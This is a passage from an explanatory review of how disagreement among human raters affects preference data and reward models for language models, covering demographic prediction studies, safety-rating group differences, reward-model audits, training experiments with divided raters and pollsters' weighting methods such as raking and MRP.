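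The other study surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples recruited by the polling company YouGov. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions that political scientists use to compare values across countries. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize personal autonomy. Participants chose among an answer from each end of the dimension, a balanced answer, and the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

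In every country, people's average choices spread widely over both dimensions, with a single peak near the balanced position. Part of this spread is probably chance, because each participant saw about seven prompts per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the three hand-written answers would typically average about 0.15 away from the midpoint on the scale of 0 to 1. The single peak suggests that opinion on these two dimensions is more like a continuum than a set of blocs, so any line between preference groups would be partly arbitrary.

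### Preferences without a matching answer

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, almost all the models' average scores fell in the secular and self-expression corner. Only 41 percent of people's scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The models were less one-sided in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some leaned toward traditional and survival values in Hindi.

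This affects training because the answers that raters compare usually come from such models. When a model generated four answers independently, at least one was traditional only 15 percent of the time, and at least one was survival-oriented 30 percent of the time. In the mourning example, a rater who wants religious consolation can vote for it only if a model has written it. If every candidate offers practical advice, the rater picks the best practical reply and the dataset records a preference for practical advice. A more representative pool of raters, a better combining rule or more votes would not reveal the problem.

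Making the model's output more random did not reliably help, since different wording can express the same values. It did help to ask for variety directly. When the researchers told one model to write four responses that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 percent and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53 percent. They then trained two Llama models toward each value, with GPT-4o picking the preferred answers. Fine-tuning on the original PRISM answers left the models' behavior almost unchanged. After fine-tuning on the more varied answers, GPT-4o judged the models better than the originals about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Because GPT-4o was the judge, the experiment shows that models can learn a value from varied answers, but not that people would like the results. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study and may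 give a different range of answers.

### Predicting judgments from demographic labels

Researchers have tested demographic labels most thoroughly on judgments of harmful or emotional language. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski and three co-authors trained a model to predict toxicity judgments, with a separate component for each demographic group, using one attribute at a time. The model did no better than one without demographic information or one with randomly shuffled groups. The title refers to the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from their group's average.

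Single attributes may be too crude to predict a rater's judgments, so Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined age, gender, race and education. They collected 147,297 judgments by 2,614 US raters on five tasks, such as deciding how polite an email is or whether a chatbot conversation is safe. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each rater's judgment from the text alone, from the text and the rater's demographic profile, or from the text and an arbitrary ID number for the rater.

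When raters from the training data judged new texts, the rater's profile improved predictions a little, and the rater's ID number improved them much more. Adding the profile to the ID number made no real difference. For raters not in the training data, the profile barely improved predictions over the text alone.

The small gain for familiar raters came mostly from people with a unique profile, such as the only Asian man in his late twenties with a college degree. A unique profile identifies one person, so the model can learn that person's habits. Profiles shared by many raters gave no consistent benefit.

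In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They used more attributes, including political ideology and sexuality, and trained a network to place raters close together if they gave the same text the same label. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's "hateful" or "toxic" predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Their main result, in the first row below, is a large improvement over a model given only the text. The other rows repeat the test with different software for turning text into numbers.

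| Text encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with demographics | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

With BERT or RoBERTa, the gain on hate speech shrinks from 0.31 to about 0.01, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. The gain on toxicity is 0.03 to 0.04. Most of the reported improvement therefore comes from comparison with an unusually weak text-only model. That model was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on majority votes but tested on individual votes.

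Even the remaining gain may not come from demographics. Zhang and Çöltekin kept the texts in the training and test sets separate, but not the raters. Of the 2,316 people who rated the hate speech data, 2,315 appear in the training set and 2,263 in the test set, so at least 2,262 of the test raters were also in the training set. For the toxicity data, at least two thirds of the test raters were. With this many attributes, many profiles probably match only one person each, so the name-tag effect could produce the same gain. A test on new raters would show whether the gain comes from demographics.

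Zhang and Çöltekin also report that raters near each other in the trained network share an education level about 2.6 to 2.9 times as often as they would by chance. But the network computes each rater's position from that rater's demographic profile, so raters with similar profiles would tend to be neighbors even before training.

### Group differences in safety ratings

Other researchers ask whether groups differ on average, rather than whether a label predicts an individual's judgment. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The 252 raters came from the United States and India, and between 60 and 104 of them rated each conversation. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied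 that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 25 White raters, 36 percent called this unsafe, compared with 70 percent of the 23 Black raters.

The researchers fitted a multilevel model, a regression that gives every rater and every conversation its own baseline. Some people call almost everything unsafe, and without these baselines a few of them could make their whole group look strict. The model uses a hidden scale from safe to unsafe, on which the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 1.

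On that scale, the effect of gender differed by ethnic group. White women were about 0.24 units closer to "unsafe" than White men, and South Asian women were about 0.69 units closer than South Asian men. East Asian women were about 0.52 units further from "unsafe" than East Asian men. If the men in each group had a 10 percent chance of calling a conversation unsafe, the chance would be about 15 percent for White women, 28 percent for South Asian women and 4 percent for East Asian women. These estimates are rough, since the 95 percent interval for the contrast between South Asian and White raters includes zero and the one for East Asian and White raters only narrowly excludes it.

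Homan and colleagues conclude that race matters mainly in combination with other traits, but their simpler model, which leaves out these combinations, also shows large differences between racial groups. On that model's scale, South Asian raters were about 1.1 units closer to "unsafe" than White raters, enough to raise a 10 percent chance of an "unsafe" rating to about 44 percent. Neither model has a term for country, so part of this gap may be a difference between Indian and American raters. Older raters also called fewer conversations unsafe, according to the fitted estimates.

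Adding the combinations barely improved the fit. The share of variation explained by the measured factors rose from 28.1 to 29.7 percent, and the share that also includes the baselines for raters and conversations stayed at 60.4 percent. Demographics account for only part of the 28.1 percent, which also includes the phase of data collection. The last phase contained more harmful conversations.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, used a stricter version of this approach on four datasets of harmful language. They gave raters and texts their own baselines, tested thousands of possible effects, and used a method that pushes small or uncertain effects toward zero. In the two datasets they could analyze in full, no effect of any single rater trait remained. An earlier analysis of one of these, a set of Reddit comments, had appeared to find demographic differences, but it lacked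 baselines for raters. The Reddit dataset contains 13,036 judgments by only 262 people, so it provides far less evidence about age or gender than the number of judgments suggests.

Some combinations of factors did still affect ratings. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, but older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. In the Reddit data, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In a third dataset, the strongest predictors among the rater variables were opinions about the particular comment, such as whether the site should remove it. Those opinions are so close to the toxicity rating itself that they explain little about why raters disagree.

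Maurer and colleagues also split the 4,309 raters of the fourth dataset into two random pools with similar demographics. Only about half of the effects that survived in one pool also survived in the other. Two pools with similar demographics can therefore seem to show different patterns of disagreement.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the dispute comes from confusing differences between groups with predictions about individuals. In the lynching conversation, Black and White raters differ by 34 percentage points, a very large gap, but race accounts for only about 12 percent of the variance in those 48 people's votes. Guessing "unsafe" for everyone would be right 52 percent of the time, and guessing from race would be right 67 percent of the time. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so the typical gap is probably smaller. If two equal groups split 55 to 45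 and 45 to 55, race would raise the accuracy of a guess from 50 to 55 percent and explain 1 percent of the variance.

The two kinds of result can come from the same data. Orlikowski and colleagues used the 350 conversations from the last phase of the study by Homan and colleagues as their safety task. On that task, their prediction model for new raters learned from only 86 people, too few to reveal how race, gender, age and education combine. This shortage of raters could explain why demographics failed to improve the model's predictions. It explains the result on the sentiment task less well, because the model learned from more than 1,000 people there and demographics still added almost nothing.

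The choice of attributes probably matters too. Orlikowski and colleagues used only the four attributes that all five of their datasets recorded, which left out ideology and religion. These may be more closely related to what people want from a text than age or education. But with each added attribute, fewer raters share a profile, and its effect becomes harder to distinguish from individual habits. The most reliable test would include raters' attitudes and evaluate the model on raters it has never seen, but neither Zhang and Çöltekin nor Orlikowski and colleagues ran it.

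Current evidence suggests that demographic groups differ on average in some of their ratings, especially of texts about a particular group, but that demographic labels predict an individual's preferences poorly. This evidence comes mainly from judgments of harm, offense and tone. Demographic labels may be better or worse at predicting which of two helpful answers a rater prefers.

### Disagreement that comes from forced choices

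Some apparent disagreement may come from the way researchers ask the question. Suppose 100 people compare two recipes for lentil soup and would all be happy with either. If they have to choose, they may split 50 to 50. The split would be the same if half of them couldn't eat the first soup and the other half couldn't eat the second. So the split alone doesn't show whether choosing one recipe for everyone would satisfy them all or leave half with soup they can't eat.

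Repeated votes help separate random choices from consistent ones, but they do not fully solve this problem. A person may always pick the shorter of two answers and still find the longer one acceptable. To find this out, researchers have to ask raters which answers are acceptable or how good each one is. If the 100 people could approve of both recipes, the first population would give each recipe 100 approvals and the second would give each 50.

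PRISM's ratings are useful because they record the strength of a preference. US participants chose the most popular model only 45 percent of the time, but this figure does not show that the other 55 percent would be dissatisfied with it, because someone who gave it 88 points and a rival 90 is counted as preferring the rival. Ratings can be hard to compare between people, since two people who like an answer equally may give it 88 and 70. In the Community Alignment survey, each participant could choose only one of four answers, so someone who chose the religious reply might also have welcomed the balanced one.

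This objection applies to comparisons, but much of the evidence of disagreement comes from other kinds of ratings. Raters of the lynching conversation judged it on its own and could say they were unsure. Of 104 people, 61 called it unsafe, 35 called it safe and only 8 were unsure. But a developer who sees an even split in comparison data should find out whether people reject the answer they did not choose before treating the raters as two groups.

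### Audits of reward models

If groups differ, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons may match some of them better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models from 2023. One test used 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with answers from 60 demographic groups, and another used PRISM. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the percentages of people who chose each answer. An alignment of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

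On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for the worst model to 0.930 for the best. Alignment depended more on the choice of model than on the choice of demographic group, but the order of the groups by alignment tended to be similar across models. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. Prompting a model to favor a particular group's views did not remove the biases.

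The alignment measure can give a higher score to a reward model that favors neither answer. Suppose 60 percent of people choose the first of two answers. A model that scores both answers equally gets percentages of 50 and 50, which are off by 10 points, so its alignment is 0.9. A model that scores the majority's answer far higher gets nearly 100 and 0, so its alignment is only about 0.6, even though it ranks the answers as most people do. Differences in alignment between reward models may therefore partly reflect how far apart their scores are. The ranking of groups may have a similar cause, because a group whose members disagree with each other will look closer to a model with nearly equal scores. Elle found that groups with more extreme political views tended to match the models worse, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

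The similar rankings across models are still a reason to check for bias, since changing the reward model might not help a poorly matched group. The audit doesn't identify the cause, which could be the raters, the text the models first learned from, or the survey format. A direct test would compare a reward model's choices with those of different groups on the same pairs of chatbot answers. The Community Alignment prompts with ten or more raters make this test possible.

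### What demographic cells can correct

Poststratification could still work for AI feedback despite the weak predictions for individuals, because it needs only average differences between the demographic groups, or cells, that it reweights. If a pool had nine White raters for every Black rater, about 39 percent would call the lynching conversation unsafe, compared with 53 percent in a target population with equal numbers of each. Reweighting by race would correct the whole error, even though race explains only about 12 percent of the variance in votes.

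The correction works only if the raters in each cell resemble the other people in it. PRISM's participants are English speakers who do paid tasks online, and a 60-year-old Brazilian among them may want different things from a chatbot than most Brazilians of that age. If people who do such work have different preferences from others in their cell, weighting by age and country won't correct the error. Cells based on religion or ideology might remove more of it, but only if the developer knows how common each view is in the target population.

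Dividing raters into finer groups soon leaves few people in each. In the intimacy task that Orlikowski and colleagues used, the most common combination of gender, age, race and education covered 16 of the 261 raters, and many combinations covered only one. Homan and colleagues had only ten Indigenous raters. They estimated that Indigenous raters with a high school education or less were about three times as likely as comparable White raters to call content unsafe, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.8 to 15.7. Giving such a small group much more weight would also magnify its errors.

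Group differences also change with the content. Homan and colleagues estimated that Indigenous women's chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20 percent for benign conversations to 53 percent for extreme ones, while White women's rose by only 11 percentage points. A statistical correction that assumed a fixed gap between the groups would be wrong for both kinds of conversation. Estimating a separate gap for each kind would avoid this but leave even fewer ratings for each estimate.

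Weights can't recover preferences for answers that no model wrote, or identify individuals who want something different from the rest of their cell. The ID-number experiment showed that several judgments by the same person are more useful for identifying these individuals than a demographic profile. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment.

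## Training experiments with divided raters

To find out how much disagreement among raters harms a model trained on their votes, researchers have to change the pool of raters, train again and compare the results, because the rate of disagreement alone doesn't show the harm. Most who have tried this used either real raters on a task simpler than language, or a language model with simulated raters.

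### From 10 raters to 100

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 people while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed at about 2,000. The average rater therefore contributed about 200 labels in the smallest pool and 20 in the largest. The raters were real people, but the tasks were simulated control tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop, and involved no language. In each comparison, a rater judged two short stretches of a robot's movement.

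The researchers compared two reward models. The first has a single encoder, the part of the network that combines the robot's positions and actions into an evaluation of the movement. The second has four encoders and a small network that weights them for each movement. The researchers trained a controller on the scores from each reward model, then graded its performance on the task on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert performance.

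With 100 raters, the single-encoder model averaged 77.4 across six locomotion tasks and the mixture averaged 84.3, but the gap was negligible with 10 raters. The mixture's score hardly changed with the number of raters, so the single encoder must have scored near 84 with 10 raters and lost about seven points as the pool grew.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that more raters bring more conflicting criteria, which a single encoder has to average. But neither the single encoder nor the mixture receives the rater's identity. The mixture sets its weights from the movement alone and gives that movement the same score for every rater, so it can't represent two people who disagree about it. The mixture was also less affected by plain errors. For each additional 10 percent of labels that the researchers flipped at random, the single encoder lost about 6.8 points and the mixture about 3.4. Random flips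 don't reflect preference groups, so at least part of the mixture's advantage is a general tolerance for bad labels.

Everyone shares the same goal for a hopping robot, so disagreement about its movements is closer to error than to a conflict of wishes. The score measures whether the robot hops well, not whether the raters got what they wanted.

### Who rates, and how the ratings are processed

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers used these ratings to fine-tune seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' new answers, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the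 time.

In one experiment, the researchers trained separate copies of each model on equal numbers of ratings from two demographic groups. In others, they changed the rating scale, how they handled disagreement, or the training method. For the training method, they compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt relative to each other.

| What differed between the two trained models | Quality measured | Difference in score |
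|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| White or Black participants' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Five-point or binary scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings or majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | Toxicity | 0.203 |

The rating scale mattered about as much as the raters' gender. Keeping every rating instead of the majority's choice mattered more than twice as much, and keeping every rating instead of only the unanimous ones mattered nearly six times as much.

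The amount of data may explain some of these differences, but it can't explain all of them. The 5,475 toxicity ratings cover 1,761 answers, so a majority vote leaves at most one label per answer. Raters disagreed on about 85 percent of answers, so the unanimous dataset had only about 260. Averaging the ratings also leaves one label per answer, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as the 0.242 from keeping every rating. Majority vote reduced it by 0.158, and using one rater's label for each answer reduced it by 0.146. Averaging keeps some information about how strongly the raters felt, which a majority vote discards.

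The effects of group were small partly because raters within each group disagreed. Agreement on toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained only on women's ratings was therefore still trained on conflicting ratings.

Ali and colleagues never mixed groups in different proportions, so their experiment measures how the choice of raters affects a model rather than the harm from combining raters who disagree. They also counted lower toxicity as an improvement for everyone, although the participants disagreed about which answers were toxic. None of the groups judged the finished models.

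### Opposed groups in one reward model

To create a sharp conflict between raters, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated three groups of 20 raters. The first group preferred concise answers, the second detailed ones, and the third technical and formal ones. Raters followed their group's preference 80 to 85 percent of the time and made 971 comparisons in all. The researchers trained one reward model on all the comparisons. They then sorted the raters into three clusters by the answers each rater had chosen, without using the true groups, and trained a separate reward model for each cluster.

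| Group | Accuracy with one model | Accuracy with separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Best served by the single model | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Second | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Third | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Everyone | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best- and worst-served groups | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The single model did no better than chance. The gain of 21 points is too large to be luck, but the narrower gap between groups could be. The researchers held back a quarter of the raters for testing, which leaves about 240 test comparisons, or roughly 80 per group. With samples this small, the difference between two groups' accuracies has a standard error of about 8 points. All three groups were the same size, so size can't explain why the single model suited one of them better, although Gopinadh and colleagues call that group the majority.

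This experiment shows that opposed preferences can cancel out in a shared score, and that separating them helps even when the clusters only partly match the true groups. The reward model was a logistic regression on fixed numerical summaries of the text, and the researchers didn't use its scores to train a language model. They tested only one set of groups, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with two groups or six.

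Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, using reward models built on a language model with half a billion parameters. Their 40 simulated raters fell into four groups, based on whether they preferred elementary or PhD-level explanations and whether they preferred humorous or serious ones. Each comparison tested one of these two traits. The researchers varied the group sizes but kept the total number of raters and comparisons the same. The last column of the table below follows from the group sizes.

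| Raters in each group | One pooled model | One model per group | Best possible for a pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50.5% | 92.2% | 50% |
| 15, 15, 5, 5 | 59.9% | 92.1% | 62.5% |

In the second row, 30 of the 40 raters prefer elementary explanations and 20 prefer humor. A single score can therefore match at most 75 percent of raters on the first trait and 50 percent on the second, an average of 62.5 percent. The pooled model came close to this limit. It was trained on about 48,000 comparisons, so a shortage of data can't explain its low accuracy.

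Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy for a small group falls. Kim and colleagues trained another version by federated learning, in which each rater's data stay on their device and a server averages the models trained there. With groups of unequal size, this version's accuracy averaged 62 percent, but it was 98 percent for one of the large groups and near 10 percent for one of the small ones.

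Federated training also showed that pooling can preserve useful information from each group's feedback. With equal groups, the averaged model started at 50 percent. After ten further training steps on a single rater's own choices, it reached 93 percent on average, slightly better than the separate models. Kim and colleagues attribute this to all the groups teaching the model to tell a humorous answer from a serious one, while their opposite views about which is better cancel out. The further training then only has to teach the model which kind the rater prefers.

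With unequal groups, ten steps did not improve the result, because the model had already learned to favor the majority's side. Drawing raters equally from each group during training raised the result to 92 percent. Training twice as long without this correction raised it to 91 percent, so the imbalance mostly slowed learning.

### More raters or more disagreement

None of these experiments varies the distance between groups, but *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) varied how similar individual raters were. Each simulated rater liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its share of adverbs. The similarity depended on $p$, the chance of liking a property, which was the same for all raters and properties. Two raters have opposite tastes on half the properties on average when $p = 0.5$, and on about 12 percent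 when $p = 0.94$.

The researchers varied $p$ while keeping 60 raters. Separately, they varied the number of raters from 20 to 100 while keeping $p$ at 0.7, and trained longer with larger pools so that each rater supplied about as many labels as before. They tested the reward models, built on a 2-billion-parameter language model, on 500 new simulated users.

An ordinary pooled reward model predicted the users' choices better when preferences were more alike. The researchers also tested a model that learns features common to all raters and then fits each new user's weights from 30 of that user's choices. Disagreement barely reduced this model's accuracy if it had enough features, and its accuracy improved with more raters. With 60 raters and $p = 0.7$, it predicted 77 percent of the users' choices correctly.

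Giving divided users one score causes an unavoidable loss, but disagreement among raters may also impair training. Barreto and colleagues tested this by fixing the users at $p = 0.65$ and changing only the raters. The pooled model did worse at predicting the users as the raters approached $p = 0.5$, where likes and dislikes balance and there is no average preference to learn.

This experiment still doesn't separate the number of groups from the distance between them, because lowering $p$ increases both. If every combination of 13 tastes counts as a group, the effective number of groups rises from about 5 at $p = 0.94$ to 8,192 at $p = 0.5$. The number of raters is a separate quantity, since 100 people could belong to two groups.

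Comparing datasets gives further evidence about the effect of distance between raters' preferences. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) used several methods to train reward models based on Llama 2 7B on three collections of preferences. In one, six simulated users had deliberately opposed tastes, and at least 30 percent of them rejected the majority's choice on 98 percent of comparisons. In another, five real people compared summaries of Reddit posts, and disagreement reached that level on only 27 percent of comparisons. The methods' results differed by up to 36 percent when users strongly disagreed, but on the Reddit summaries nearly all methods tied, including an ordinary pooled model. The number of users can't explain this contrast because it was almost the same in both collections, but they also differed in subject and in whether the users were real,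 which could also explain it.

In the third collection, the pooled model failed for one of the eight simulated users. That user agreed with the majority only 33 percent of the time. Training a separate model for each user fixed this. But when Dong and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model on individual users, its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20 percent where users' preferences diverged.

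Other experiments with the Reddit summaries also found small gains from separating real raters. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 raters into two clusters. The pooled model was right 52.1 percent of the time, and the two cluster models 53.2 and 52.7 percent. All three figures are so close to chance that the models had learned little about anyone's preferences. Kim and colleagues got higher accuracy with 34 raters and a larger model. After fine-tuning on each rater's own choices, their ordinary federated model reached 71.5 percent, and the version that drew equally from the discovered groups reached 72.4 percent.

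These small gains are unsurprising, because each of the five raters that Dong and colleagues studied agreed with the majority on 81 to 87 percent of the summaries, which left little conflict to resolve. A much better test would use real raters who are as sharply divided as the simulated ones. Other experiments vary the groups' shares or weights, including tests of SharedRep-RLHF at different minority shares and sortition-weighted training.

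### Number, distance or too few labels

The effective number of groups, $N$, helps to show how number and distance combine. If each group is united, two raters drawn at random can disagree only if they come from different groups, which happens with probability $1 - 1/N$. Let $d$ be the average chance that raters from two different groups disagree. The chance that any two raters disagree is then

$$D = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) d$$

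If $d$ stays the same, going from two equal groups to four raises disagreement by half. Going from four to eight raises it by only a sixth, and adding more groups beyond eight raises it by at most another seventh. Doubling $d$ doubles the disagreement at any $N$.

When raters choose between two answers, $D$ also can't exceed one half, because no split is more even than 50-50. Two equal groups that disagree about everything reach this limit, and so do the four equal groups in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In either case, a pooled model can do no better than chance. Four groups can't all disagree with one another, because at least two of any three must choose the same answer.

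The best-supported causes of a pooled model's losses are therefore distance and how evenly the raters split. More groups can add to the losses when distance stays the same, but none of these experiments isolates that effect, and the formula suggests that it shrinks quickly. A shortage of labels can't be the main cause in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because the pooled model had plenty and still failed. A shortage matters more for separate models, as in the mourning example.

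The loss in the robot experiment is harder to explain. If each rater counts as a group, increasing the number of raters from 10 to 100 raises $1 - 1/N$ only from 0.90 to 0.99. Ten raters drawn at random should already show most of the disagreement among 100.

Fewer labels per rater is not an obvious cause either. Barreto and colleagues derived an upper bound on the gap between a reward model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. With $m$ raters who each make $n$ comparisons, the main term is proportional to

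$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}$$

where $W$ is how much the error varies between one rater's comparisons and $B$ is how much the average error varies between raters. If the total $mn$ is fixed, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different person. By this reasoning, 2,000 labels from 100 people should be more informative than 2,000 from 10.

Yuan and colleagues found the opposite for the single encoder. The bound concerns predictions of people's votes, while they measured the robot's performance, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But the mismatch makes their result weak evidence about fragmentation. Repeating the experiment with many random sets of ten raters would show whether pools of that size are reliably better or one set happened to be unusually consistent.

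### Separating the three causes

A first version of a decisive experiment could use simulated raters and a language-model reward model. Each comparison would test one of eight traits, such as humor or length, and each group would have a fixed preference on each trait. The experimenter could choose the preferences of eight groups so that any two disagree on exactly four traits. In one such arrangement, all eight groups agree on one trait and split four to four on each of the other seven. Five runs would then be enough to change one cause at a time.

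| Run | Equal groups | Disagreement between any two groups | Comparisons per group | Best possible accuracy for a pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 50% | 8,000 | 75% |
| More groups | 8 | 50% | 8,000 | 56% |
| Greater distance | 2 | 100% | 8,000 | 50% |
| Fewer labels | 2 | 50% | 2,000 | 75% |
| More groups, same total | 8 | 50% | 2,000 | 56% |

In every run, the experimenter would train a pooled model and a separate model for each group, and report accuracy for each group. The last column gives the highest accuracy possible when using one score for everyone. If the pooled model falls short of that limit, it has also failed to learn something it could have learned from the votes. Separate models could reach 100 percent in every run, so if they do worse only in the runs with 2,000 comparisons per group, the cause is a shortage of labels. The final run represents a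 developer with a fixed budget of 16,000 comparisons who discovers that the population has eight groups instead of two.

A version with real people would need many votes from each rater, so the experimenter could identify groups from half the votes and test the models on the other half. It should also go beyond reward models by training a language model on each set of scores and asking members of every group how satisfied they are with its answers. None of these studies asked about satisfaction.

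## How pollsters handle fragmented electorates

Pollsters have worked for decades on correcting unrepresentative samples and measuring how uncertain their estimates are. They rarely have to choose a rule for combining opinions, because electoral law sets how votes turn into seats. They can also test their methods by comparing each forecast with the election result.

### Weighting a lopsided sample

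Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people about a proposal, 700 of them young and 300 old, but the population is 40 percent young and 60 percent old. Support is 70 percent among the young respondents and 40 percent among the old ones, so support in the raw sample is 61 percent. Poststratification weights each group's support by its share of the population, which gives 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 = 52 percent.

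The pollster can get the same result by giving each young respondent a weight of 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, and each old respondent a weight of 0.6/0.3, or 2. This costs some precision, because the estimate now leans heavily on 300 people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would give about the same precision:

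$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{700 \times 0.57^2 + 300 \times 2^2} \approx 700$$

The margin of error rises from about 3.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Kish's formula is an approximation that uses only the weights, not the answers. An exact calculation for this example gives an effective sample size of about 740.

Weighting loses more precision when the pool differs more from the population. In the mourning example, the strongly religious raters were 2 percent of the first pool and 10 percent of the population, so each would get a weight of 5. With all four groups weighted correctly, 1,000 comparisons from that pool would be about as informative as 600 from a pool that matched the population. This assumes one comparison per rater, since several judgments by the same person usually add less information.

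Pollsters often know the population totals for each attribute but not for combinations of attributes, and raking needs only the separate totals. Suppose 400 of the young respondents and 100 of the old ones are graduates, and graduates are 30 percent of the population. The pollster first weights the sample to match the age totals. Graduates then make up 43 percent of the weighted sample, so the pollster multiplies their weights by 0.70 and everyone else's by about 1.23. This corrects the share of graduates but lowers the share of young people from 40 percent to 37. A second round of both adjustments brings it to 39.9 percent, and further rounds remove the rest of the error.

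Raking keeps the sample's own association between age and education. If young graduates answer surveys more often than their age and education would separately predict, they remain overrepresented. Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, add that raking on many attributes can produce highly variable weights and unstable estimates. Pollsters often cap the weights for this reason, which leaves part of the imbalance uncorrected.

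Weights that balance a whole sample can also leave a small group within it unbalanced. In *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, Soler first applied the national weights from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, and found that 48 percent of federal employees had voted Democratic. Soler then raked the federal employees to official figures on their age, gender, race, education and location, and the share rose to 57 percent. No separate count of federal employees' votes exists to confirm the higher figure, but the nine-point change shows how much a small group's estimate can depend on the weights.

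### Estimating opinion in nearly empty cells

Full poststratification needs an estimate for every combination of attributes. Five age bands, two genders, five levels of education and five regions make 5 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 250 cells. A sample of 1,000 then has four respondents per cell on average, and four people can only produce an estimate of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. *Introduction to Mister P*, an online guide to survey adjustment, uses 50 US states and four other attributes, which make 12,000 cells. Its example survey has 5,000 respondents, so at least 7,000 cells are empty.

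A pollster can merge cells or weight by one attribute at a time, but both approaches lose information about combinations. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) keeps all the cells and uses a regression to fill them. The pollster first models each respondent's answer as a function of that person's attributes:

$$P(\text{support}) = \sigma\big(\beta + \alpha^{\text{age}} + \alpha^{\text{gender}} + \alpha^{\text{education}} + \alpha^{\text{region}}\big)$$

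Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, $\beta$ is a baseline, and each $\alpha$ is the effect of belonging to one category. The model estimates 5 + 2 + 5 + 5 = 17 effects instead of 250 cell averages. The pollster can add effects for combinations, such as gender and education, where there is reason to expect them.

Next, the pollster predicts support in all 250 cells, including the empty ones, and averages the predictions, weighting each cell by its census population. Averaging over all the cells gives a national estimate, and averaging over one region's cells gives a regional one.

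The word "multilevel" refers to how the regression treats small categories. It assumes that the effects for, say, the five regions come from a common distribution, and it estimates from the data how widely they spread. This produces partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a small group toward the overall average. In a simplified version with one set of groups, the estimate for group $g$ is

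$$\hat\theta_g = \frac{\dfrac{n_g}{\sigma_y^2}\,\bar y_g + \dfrac{1}{\sigma_b^2}\,\mu}{\dfrac{n_g}{\sigma_y^2} + \dfrac{1}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of respondents in the group, $\bar y_g$ their average answer, $\mu$ the overall mean, $\sigma_y^2$ the variance of individual responses, and $\sigma_b$ the standard deviation between groups.

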